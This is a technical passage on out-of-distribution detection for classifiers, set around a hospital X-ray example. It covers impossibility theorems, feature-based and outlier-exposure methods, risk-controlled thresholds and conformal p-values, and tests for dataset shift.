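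They ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by performance on each task. The rank correlation between the regret task and OOD detection was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD ones, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. These figures are for log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. With two other losses the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.53, and on a dataset of faces labelled by age they were 0.64 and 0.47. Fourteen methods are also too few for a precise estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.65.

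A good result on OOD detection is weak evidence that a method will do well on the regret task, which is to find the inputs on which a better classifier would help. Results on error detection were much more informative on CIFAR-10H, where their rank correlation with the regret task was 0.96 and regret made up most of the classifier's expected loss. On one set of tree photographs, with a classifier trained on the full distribution of human labels, regret made up only 23% of the loss and the correlation fell to 0.25. A hospital that wants to avoid wrong labels should therefore compare methods on error detection. One that wants to pass difficult images to a better classifier should compare them on regret if it has repeated labels for its images. Either hospital also needs a test that includes OOD images if they are common.

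### When one pair of densities is enough

Heng and Soh take a more unified view, in which the densities of correct and wrong predictions cover every kind of shift. Under covariate shift this is right, since $\eta(x)$ still gives the best ranking. Under semantic shift, their approach counts foreign inputs as wrong predictions. If there are $k$ foreign inputs for every in-distribution one, the chance that a prediction in the mixed stream is right becomes

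$$\eta_{\text{mix}}(x) = \frac{\eta(x)}{1 + k\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by $\eta_{\text{mix}}$ rejects the most bad predictions, including those on out-of-distribution inputs, for any given share of correct predictions lost. In the X-ray example, $\eta_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.89 for sharp images, 0.59 for tilted, 0.56 for faint and 0.31 for blurred. The joint cost ranks tilted images below faint ones because it penalizes rejecting any in-distribution image, while the lemma's criterion penalizes only rejecting correct predictions. A hospital that considers it harmless to reject a wrong prediction should prefer the ranking by $\eta_{\text{mix}}$.

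This ranking depends on how common foreign images are. With 400 of them instead of 200, $\eta_{\text{mix}}$ falls to 0.45 for tilted images and 0.48 for faint ones, which reverses their order. The ranking also assumes that accepting a foreign image is as harmful as any other mistake. If it is five times as harmful, the hospital can count each foreign image five times in the density of wrong predictions and still needs only one pair of densities. But the hospital needs examples of foreign images to estimate that density, and Heng and Soh fitted theirs without any.

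## What cannot be learned from in-distribution data alone

The best test for out-of-distribution inputs requires the density ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, but the training data contain no information about $p_{\text{out}}$. A detector fitted only to in-distribution data therefore relies on an assumption about which out-of-distribution inputs will arrive, and an assumption that improves detection of one kind can make the detector worse at finding others.

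Suppose 10% of a hospital's usual X-rays are overexposed and 10% are underexposed. One scanner fault would make every image overexposed, and another would make every image underexposed. If the hospital is willing to reject 10% of its usual images, the best detector for the first fault rejects all overexposed images, and the best detector for the second rejects all underexposed images. Each catches every image from its own fault and none from the other. A detector that rejects half of each group catches half the faulty images under either fault. With the same 10% limit, the shares that a detector using only exposure catches under the two faults can't add up to more than 100%.

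The same conflict affects the AUROC. A score that ranks overexposed images lowest and underexposed ones next has an AUROC of 0.95 for overexposure and 0.85 for underexposure. Ranking both groups equally low gives 0.90 for each. More training data cannot determine which ranking is better, because the usual images are the same whichever fault occurs later.

### What the theorems rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms that receive only labelled in-distribution examples and output a rule for labelling or rejecting each input. The algorithm chooses this rule from a fixed set, such as the rules a given network can represent. It is judged over a family of possible situations, each with its own in-distribution distribution, foreign distribution and share of foreign inputs. Detection is *learnable* if, as the number of examples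 grows, the algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest that any rule in the set can reach, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

If the family contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable unless all the rules reject the same inputs. One reason is that the best rule can depend on how common foreign inputs are, which the algorithm cannot determine from the training data. Suppose only the first scanner fault can occur. Rejecting overexposed images makes fewer errors than accepting them if more than about 9% of all images are faulty, and more errors otherwise. Detection is therefore unlearnable here, even though the hospital knows exactly what the foreign images look like.

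AUROC doesn't depend on the share of foreign inputs, but there are impossibility results for it too. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two situations with the same in-distribution data. In each, the foreign distribution always produces a single input, which also occurs in-distribution. If that input differs between the two situations, detection is not learnable for the usual network scores. The two scanner faults have this form when exposure is the only input.

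Both examples depend on overlap between usual and foreign images, but removing the overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that for ordinary neural networks, detection is learnable in the family of all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. With a single in-distribution class, the set of rules the learner chooses from must also contain almost every conceivable rule, so learnability in the finite case offers little practical help.

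Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that it holds for any set of rules, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another. Foreign inputs could lie at any point between the training examples, and a rule that rejects every such point also rejects nearly all new in-distribution inputs. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are foreign, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With 10% foreign inputs, this limit is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

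Franc and colleagues extended the impossibility result to detectors that must reject both likely errors and foreign inputs. No algorithm that uses only in-distribution data can come arbitrarily close to the best joint rule for every pair of distributions. In the scanner example, if the network makes no mistakes and the detector must accept 90% of the usual images, the best rule for each fault accepts no faulty images. But any single rule that meets this requirement accepts at least half of the faulty images under one of the faults.

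### Conditions under which learning is possible

These theorems require one algorithm to succeed against every alternative. Garov and Chaudhuri show that narrower assumptions make learning possible. In the table, "fixed sample size" means that the same number of examples is enough for every distribution that meets the assumption.

| Assumption | Detector that works | Fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
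| Every foreign input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all in-distribution inputs | Accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training example | Yes, if the in-distribution inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the foreign density is smooth to a known degree | Accept inputs very close to a training example | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution density is smooth to a known degree | Accept inputs where the estimated density is high | Yes, under the same condition |
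| No overlap, and the in-distribution inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Accept inputs inside the smallest convex region that contains the training examples | No, in two or more dimensions |

The first assumption describes far-OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible performance. But the number of examples needed can be enormous. If in-distribution inputs evenly fill a ball in 100 dimensions and $\tau$ is half its radius, covering most of the ball takes about $2^{100}$ examples, or roughly $10^{30}$. Real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, which reduces the number by an unknown amount.

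The smoothness assumptions allow out-of-distribution inputs to be arbitrarily close to in-distribution ones, so near-OOD detection may be possible under them. Convexity is hard to defend for images, since it would require the pixel-by-pixel average of two chest X-rays to be a possible chest X-ray.

Fang and colleagues give another condition, in which some rule makes no errors and the density of an equal mixture of in-distribution and foreign inputs stays between two positive limits. Foreign inputs must then fill all the space that in-distribution inputs leave empty, with a density that varies by at most a constant factor. Bishop made nearly the same assumption in 1994 to justify flagging low-density inputs.

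### What a classifier's features leave out

A classifier can give images from a new class nearly the same features as images from its training classes, even when their pixels are very different. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to separate cats from vehicles, and the features of the two animals almost entirely overlapped.

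Li and colleagues tested how well the features of larger networks separate in-distribution images from foreign ones. They used four ImageNet classifiers and three foreign sets: Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each pair of classifier and foreign set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both in-distribution and foreign images. On the harder foreign sets, the oracle still confused some new in-distribution and foreign images.

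Their claim that the oracle's remaining error is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If out-of-distribution features formed a ring around the in-distribution ones, the oracle would do no better than chance, while the Mahalanobis score would separate them perfectly. The oracle is still a useful reference point, because in a later comparison on ImageNet-OOD it beat the best of six standard scores for all twelve networks.

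A second source of error is the many feature directions that don't help separate the two groups. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the combined in-distribution and foreign features varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

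But choosing the directions requires out-of-distribution images, and on one transformer the choice did not transfer to other datasets. The 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only in-distribution data, improved the transformers' detection of ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

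### Two kinds of uncertainty

Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about an input's label, but OOD detection requires a measure of uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier may be uncertain whether to label a photograph of a laptop on a desk "laptop" or "desk", even though the photograph is an ordinary ImageNet image. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with more than one valid label. The classifiers were more uncertain about these than about other ImageNet images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

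The opposite error is giving a foreign image a confident label. On the striped patterns in Textures, the logit-based scores did about as well as random guessing. Across 14 networks and three foreign sets, the MSP averaged an FPR95 of 66.5%.

Some researchers try to isolate *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited data, for example by measuring how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes as in-distribution data accumulate, even though foreign inputs remain possible. They trained a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a distribution over its weights, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it became worse at detecting foreign images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary final layer. This is a good argument against using epistemic uncertainty to measure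 how foreign an input is, but ensembles could still help when data are limited.

### How far the criticism reaches

Many systems only need to reject inputs that the classifier would mislabel. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs based on image captions. The logit-based scores had an FPR95 of at least 95%, which is a complete failure at OOD detection. But the new pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so accepting them does harm only where BART is wrong. Li and colleagues make the related point that under mild covariate shift, many users would rather have a classifier that handles the new inputs than one that flags them.

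This reply does not cover semantic shift, where every accepted foreign input is an error.

Larger networks trained on more varied data do separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs better. The MSP's FPR95 fell from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for the largest DINOv2 transformer on ImageNet-OOD, and from 70% to 45% on iNaturalist. But the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for the largest transformer. Some of the apparent gains from pretraining also come from overlap with the test data. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain many of the best networks, and Li and colleagues found a jump in AUROC for those networks with almost no change in accuracy. These networks' results on ImageNet-OOD are therefore not evidence that they can detect objects that were missing from pretraining.

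The strongest reply to the theorems is that nobody has to defend against every conceivable foreign distribution. A hospital can list plausible problems, such as images of other body parts, new scanners and diseases missing from the label list, and choose features that respond to them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties such as separation. But in-distribution data cannot confirm that these properties hold, so the hospital has to check them with examples of the foreign inputs it expects.

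### Training with auxiliary outliers

*Outlier exposure*, which Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a set of outside images to the training data. The network learns to predict the right label for in-distribution images and equal probabilities for the auxiliary ones. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the auxiliary images, $m(x)$ the largest true class probability for an in-distribution image, and $r(x) = p_{\text{aux}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. With $K$ classes, minimising the combined loss at each input gives

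$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{m(x) + \lambda\, r(x)/K}{1 + \lambda\, r(x)}$$

The MSP now falls as the density ratio rises. Nothing in ordinary training makes a classifier's MSP do this. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m = 0.95$, an image that never occurs in the auxiliary set gets an MSP of 0.95, and an image ten times as common in the auxiliary set as in-distribution gets 0.24. This is the right ratio for detecting foreign images only if the auxiliary images resemble the ones that will arrive.

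Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using photographs from other classes as the auxiliary set. Detection improved on most of the six foreign sets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the auxiliary photographs. The network also became less accurate on ordinary test images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that came from other collections or had added corruption. A perfectly trained network would not lose accuracy, because adding the same amount to every class probability leaves the top label unchanged. The loss must come from how a real network generalises from the auxiliary images, so other networks and auxiliary sets may do better.

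Adding an "unseen" class separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because a perfect network would give that class the probability $\lambda r/(1+\lambda r)$, which does not depend on the label. This method needs representative outliers just as much. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. The network put bottles and cans in the unseen class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

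### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A hospital can record the images that its system receives instead of guessing what will arrive. If the first scanner fault occurs and 20% of incoming images are faulty, the share of overexposed images rises from 10% to 28%, and the share of underexposed ones falls to 8%. The hospital can tell from these changes which fault it has, without labelling any images.

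POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, learns the density ratio from such a mixture, as the second plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues does. An ordinary logistic model is wrong for telling known in-distribution images from recorded ones, because some recorded images are themselves in-distribution. If the two samples are equally large and half the recorded images are foreign, even a perfectly typical image has only a two-thirds chance of coming from the known sample. POSCOD therefore uses

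$$P(\text{known sample} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + e^{\theta^\top \phi(x)}}$$

where $\phi(x)$ contains the features and a constant, and training chooses $\theta$ and $a$. The limit of two-thirds corresponds to $a = 0.5$, and the fitted $a$ also gives an estimate of the share of foreign images.

The formula is exact if in-distribution and foreign features follow Gaussians with the same covariance. POSCOD also assumes that the foreign distribution is not a mixture that includes the in-distribution one. Without this assumption, one could not distinguish a scanner that fails on every second image from one that always fails but supplies half as many images.

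The method does worse when fewer of the recorded images are foreign. With ImageNet as the training data and SSB-Hard as the foreign set, the area under the joint risk curve was 6.4% when half the recorded images were foreign and 17.2% when a tenth were, which is about the same as for the MSP alone. On iNaturalist, whose images are easier to separate, the area rose only from 4.2% to 4.5%. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail when the share of foreign images is close to zero.

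They also state that POSCOD's weighted sum consistently beats existing scores, but their tables contain an exception. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, the weighted sum had an area of 8.9%, against 6.7% for the MSP and 5.4% for nearest neighbours.

None of these experiments tests an unforeseen shift, because the foreign images for training and testing always came from the same dataset. When a new kind of foreign image appears, the detector may accept such images until the hospital has collected enough examples for the detector to learn to reject them. The method also assumes that the familiar part of the stream has not changed. If the hospital starts taking more bedside X-rays and these are often overexposed, the detector will learn to treat overexposed images as foreign, even if the network labels them correctly.

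## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A score ranks inputs, but the hospital must still choose the lowest score it will accept. Suppose it wants at most 2% errors among accepted predictions. Accepting every prediction with an MSP of at least 0.98 would achieve this if the network were calibrated, but the hospital can't assume that. It can instead count errors on a *calibration set*, a sample of labelled images not used to train the network or design the score.

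The counts vary by chance, so a guarantee has to allow for an unlucky sample. The methods below work with any score, including the MSP and distances in feature space. A poor score leads to more rejections but does not invalidate the guarantee.

### Bounding the selective risk

Suppose 1,000 calibration images score above a threshold and the network mislabels 10 of them. The observed selective risk is 1%, but the true risk could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use as an upper bound the risk $b$ at which so few errors would have only a small probability $\delta$:

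$$\sum_{j=0}^{10} \binom{1000}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{1000-j} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the solution is $b = 1.69\%$. If the true risk were $1.69\%$, we would expect about 17 errors and would see 10 or fewer only 5% of the time. For a threshold fixed in advance, the bound therefore falls below the true risk for at most 5% of possible calibration sets.

A hospital that tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one gives luck more chances. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk* (SGR), limits the number of tries by using a binary search:

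1. Sort the $n$ calibration images by score and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Compute the bound for the accepted images, using $\delta/k$ instead of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2 n$ rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target risk, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat until the search has tried $k$ thresholds.

If each of the $k$ bounds fails with probability at most $\delta/k$, the chance that at least one fails is at most $k \times \delta/k = \delta$. With 2,000 calibration images, $k$ is 11, and using $\delta/k$ instead of $\delta$ raises the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 from 1.69% to 2.14%.

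The proof has a gap because it treats the thresholds as fixed, although the search chooses each one based on the error counts at the previous ones. The correction is still sufficient if the thresholds lie on a fixed grid and the true selective risk never falls as coverage grows. In that case, once a threshold with acceptable risk fails, the search moves only to stricter thresholds, which also have acceptable risk. A threshold with unacceptable risk can therefore first pass only on one fixed route of at most $k$ thresholds. But the risk can fall as coverage grows if some of the most confident predictions are wrong, and the proof does not cover that case. The published algorithm also returns the last threshold it tries, even if the bound there is above the target. Keeping the last threshold that passed avoids this problem.

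*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the gap by treating the choice of threshold as a multiple-testing problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which certifies a system that checks mathematical answers, describes two simple options. The first is to fix a grid of thresholds in advance and divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 becomes 2.51%. The second is to choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and compute a single bound on the rest. This needs no correction but leaves fewer images for computing the bound. For 5 errors in 500, the bound is 2.09%.

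Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with the MSP as the score and $\delta = 0.001$:

| Data and network | Target risk | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.46% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |

All four networks met their targets. On ImageNet, the more accurate ResNet-50 could accept more images at the same target.

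### Conformal p-values for foreign inputs

Few hospitals have labelled examples of the foreign images they will receive, so they cannot bound the share of foreign images that pass. They can still limit the *false-alarm rate*, the share of in-distribution images that the detector flags. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare the score of a new image $x$ with the scores of $n$ in-distribution calibration images:

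$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \le s(x)}{n+1}$$

With 999 calibration scores, this *conformal p-value* is at most 0.01 when no more than 9 of them are at or below the new score. If the new image is in-distribution and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has exactly a 1% chance of being among the lowest ten.

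This 1% is an average over calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. Across sets of 999 scores, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. It is between 0.54% and 1.57% for nine sets in ten and above 1% for about 46%.

A stricter threshold gives a high-probability guarantee. If the hospital flags an image only when at most 5 calibration scores are no higher than the image's score, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% for more than 90% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate drops to 0.6%, so there are also fewer detections. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) sets the threshold of an image detector this way.

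Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values to make the guarantee cover every threshold at once, so the hospital can choose its threshold later. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

### Many inputs and one calibration set

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 images a month, of which 100 are foreign. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that catches 80 of the foreign images also flags 99 usual ones, so 55% of its alarms are false. The expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs is the *false discovery rate* (FDR).

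The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. With $q = 10\%$ and 10,000 images, flagging 100 requires all their p-values to be at most 0.001. This is the smallest p-value that 999 calibration scores can produce, so the procedure flags either no images or at least 100. Finding a few foreign images in a batch this large requires more calibration data.

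The p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If the calibration set contains few low scores, every new image gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two in-distribution images is $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.001 here. This correlation is tiny, but its effect adds up over the many pairs in a large batch. Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether the batch contains any foreign input, assumes they are independent. With three times as many new images as calibration images, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is above 71%.

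Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR below $q$ under this kind of positive dependence. But *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) emphasises that the FDR is itself an average. An FDR of 10% could mean no false alarms in nine batches and only false alarms in the tenth.

### Limiting both kinds of misdiagnosis

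A low selective risk can hide a high error rate in one class. Suppose a two-class network makes decisions on 900 healthy and 100 ill patients, and mislabels 1% of the healthy and 10% of the ill. Its selective risk is only 1.9%.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit the error rate within each true class, counting only patients who receive a decision. Their method compares a score that is higher for one class with two thresholds. It assigns that class above the upper threshold, assigns the other class below the lower one, and leaves patients in between undecided. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) had already studied how to meet both limits with the fewest indecisions. Rava and Gang add a guarantee for finite samples.

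Their procedure tries every pair of thresholds on the calibration set. For each pair and each class, it counts $e$ wrong and $c$ correct decisions and computes

$$B = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \frac{r^{e}(1-r)^{c}}{\alpha^{e}(1-\alpha)^{c}}\,dr$$

where $\alpha$ is the error limit for that class. $B$ averages how much better an error rate $r$ below the limit explains the counts than an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ does. A pair passes if $B$ exceeds a critical value in both classes. The procedure then takes the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among all passing pairs. If these cross, it uses the upper one for both and decides every case. Rava and Gang prove that the resulting pair also passes.

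Searching so many pairs requires no correction for their number. If the true error rate is exactly $\alpha$, $B$ is a *martingale* from one decision to the next, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. It starts at 1, so the chance that it ever exceeds $1/\eta$ is at most $\eta$. Rava and Gang show that one such process per class bounds $B$ for every pair whose error rate is too high. Such a pair can therefore pass only if this process crosses the critical value, and they calculate the exact probability of that crossing.

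For 95% confidence that both 10% limits hold, 51 error-free decisions in each class are enough to pass. A single pair fixed in advance would need 35 in each class, so searching every pair requires only 16 more.

A test of the method used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with both error limits set at 25%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, both error rates were centred below 25%. A standard method that decides every case kept one error rate below 25%, but the other was well above it. The new method controls both error rates by leaving some cases undecided, and it may leave every case undecided if the score cannot separate the classes at all.

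The guarantee still holds under label shift because each error rate is measured within one true class. If more ill patients arrive but their X-rays look the same as before, their scores have the same distribution, and the network mislabels the same share of them. In the example above, if ill patients rise from 10% to 40% of the decided cases, the error rates within the two classes remain 1% and 10%, but the selective risk rises from 1.9% to 4.6%, which would violate a 2% guarantee from SGR.

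The guarantee does not cover the reliability of a diagnosis, which still depends on how common the illness is. A new scanner can invalidate the guarantee itself by changing the images within each class.

### How covariate shift breaks the guarantee

Conformal p-values require the calibration scores and the new score to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The binomial bound requires the scores to be independent draws from one distribution, which also makes them exchangeable.

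Suppose the 1,000 accepted calibration predictions include 900 from scanner A, with 4 errors, and 100 from scanner B, with 6 errors. The bound on the selective risk is 1.69%, as before. The network then moves to a hospital where 60% of accepted predictions come from scanner B. If the observed error rates are accurate, the selective risk there is 0.4 × 0.44% + 0.6 × 6%, or 3.8%. The bound fails even though the relation between image and label has not changed. More calibration data from the first hospital would only give a more precise bound on the risk at that hospital. A limit on false alarms fails in the same way if usual images from scanner B tend to get lower scores.

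### Weighting the calibration data

One remedy is to weight each calibration image by the density ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, so that the weighted calibration set matches the new stream. In the example, the weight is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for scanner A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for scanner B. The weighted error rate is (4 × 0.44 + 6 × 6)/1,000, or 3.8%, which is correct.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested weighting on measurements of aircraft wing noise. They constructed intervals that should contain 90% of the true values. After an artificial covariate shift, the intervals contained only 82.2%, but weighting with the exact ratios raised this to 90.8%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a similar method handles label shift.

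Weighting makes the results less stable because a few images can dominate. Tibshirani and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

For the two scanners this is 265, so the 1,000 accepted predictions give an estimate about as precise as 265 unweighted ones would. Most of the estimate depends on 100 images with 6 errors, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate for such images is 11.5%.

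Bounds based on the largest weight can overstate how much calibration data is effectively lost to reweighting. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but about 1% of the new one, and has a weight of 21. A worst-case bound treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves that, for a method with a 5% error limit, the main term depends instead on the average weight in the 5% of the new population with the largest weights. That average is 5.2, so the effective loss of data is much smaller.

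For foreign inputs, Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, replace the count in the conformal p-value with a sum of weights. Adapted to scores that are low for suspicious images, their formula is

$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s(x_i)\le s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The weights should depend only on properties that the hospital allows to change, such as the scanner. If they also reflected the arrival of knee X-rays, the test would treat those images as expected inputs. With the scanner weights and 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value for an image from scanner B is about 0.6% instead of 0.1%, so foreign images from that scanner are harder to flag.

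Jin and Candès also show that weighting can break the positive dependence that the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure relies on. They propose a procedure that recalculates the cut-off for each input and keeps the FDR guarantee, though the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also stayed within its limit in their experiments. If the estimated weights are wrong by a factor of at most 1.2, the guaranteed limit on the FDR rises from 10% to at most 14.4%, because it is multiplied by the square of that factor.

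Hospitals usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled images. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guarantee both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage after covariate shift. It proves that if only an upper limit on the weights is known, no fixed amount of data is enough in every case. Its practical method therefore assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of predefined groups, such as images from different scanners.

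The method guaranteed a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these guarantees failed. Liu and colleagues also tried to certify a question-answering system that moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to questions about news articles. The method returned no threshold, and their later analysis suggested that the required coverage was unachievable at the permitted risk.

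## Testing whether a batch of inputs has shifted

The guarantees on a threshold can fail when the inputs change, so a hospital that relies on a threshold needs to detect such changes. A single image often isn't enough, as with the winter rise in pneumonia. If the share of patients labelled with pneumonia doubles from 10% to 20%, one such label is only twice as likely as before. But if the images are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the labels in a typical winter batch of 200 are about 7,000 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one.

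This product is the best statistic for testing a batch, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but computing it requires knowing the distribution of the new inputs. *Two-sample tests* avoid this by comparing the new batch directly with a reference batch, usually held-out data from before deployment. They raise an alarm if a statistic is larger than it would be in, say, 95% of cases without a shift.

### Three kinds of test

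The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* (KS) test compares one number per image, such as the MSP. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the fractions of each batch with a value of at most $t$. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_t \big|F_{\text{ref}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\big|$$

If the score is continuous and there is no shift, the distribution of $D$ depends only on the batch sizes. With $n$ images in each batch, the 5% threshold is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.19 for 100 images and 0.14 for 200. If 30% of the reference images and 45% of the new ones have an MSP below 0.80, and the gap is no larger at any other value, then $D = 0.15$. The test would signal a shift with 200 images per batch but not with 100.

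A network with ten classes has ten softmax outputs, and testing each at the 5% level would cause too many false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for 100 images from 0.19 to 0.24. Because each test covers only one output, the tests can miss changes in how the outputs vary together. For example, if a fault makes two previously independent measurements always equal, each may keep its old distribution, so separate tests could miss the fault.

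*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the outputs or features at once. It uses a *kernel* $\kappa(x, x')$, a measure of similarity that is usually 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The squared statistic is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{\kappa}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,new}}$$

where each term is an average over pairs of different images. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the reference batch, 0.52 within the new one and 0.47 between them, the result is 0.08. To find out whether 0.08 is unusual, a *permutation test* mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split.

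With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, MMD detects any difference between two distributions. In small batches, it can miss a change confined to a few of many features. For example, if images have 100 independent features of variance 1, the average squared distance between two of them is 200. Shifting one feature by a standard deviation raises the average between an original image and a shifted one only to 201. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the batch size.

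The third kind of test trains a *domain classifier* to tell reference images from new ones, using half of each batch, and measures its accuracy on the other half. Without a shift, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a 50% chance for each image, so 61 correct out of 100 is significant at the 5% level. The test can miss a shift if the classifier has too few images to learn from. Even the best possible classifier has an accuracy only half the total variation distance between the two distributions above 50%. If a fault affects 10% of the new images, the classifier's accuracy is at most 55%, and the test needs nearly 400 held-out images to have an even chance of detecting the fault.

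### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

Most later work builds on the comparison that Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They altered test sets from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the images, rotating and enlarging them, making adversarial changes (small changes designed to fool a network), removing images of one class, or combining these. Most of the changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images (or, for removal, of the images in that class). They then applied each test to several representations of the images, using 10 to 10,000 test images. For a selection of the tests, the table gives the share of shifts that each detected at the 5% level.

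| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Softmax outputs, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
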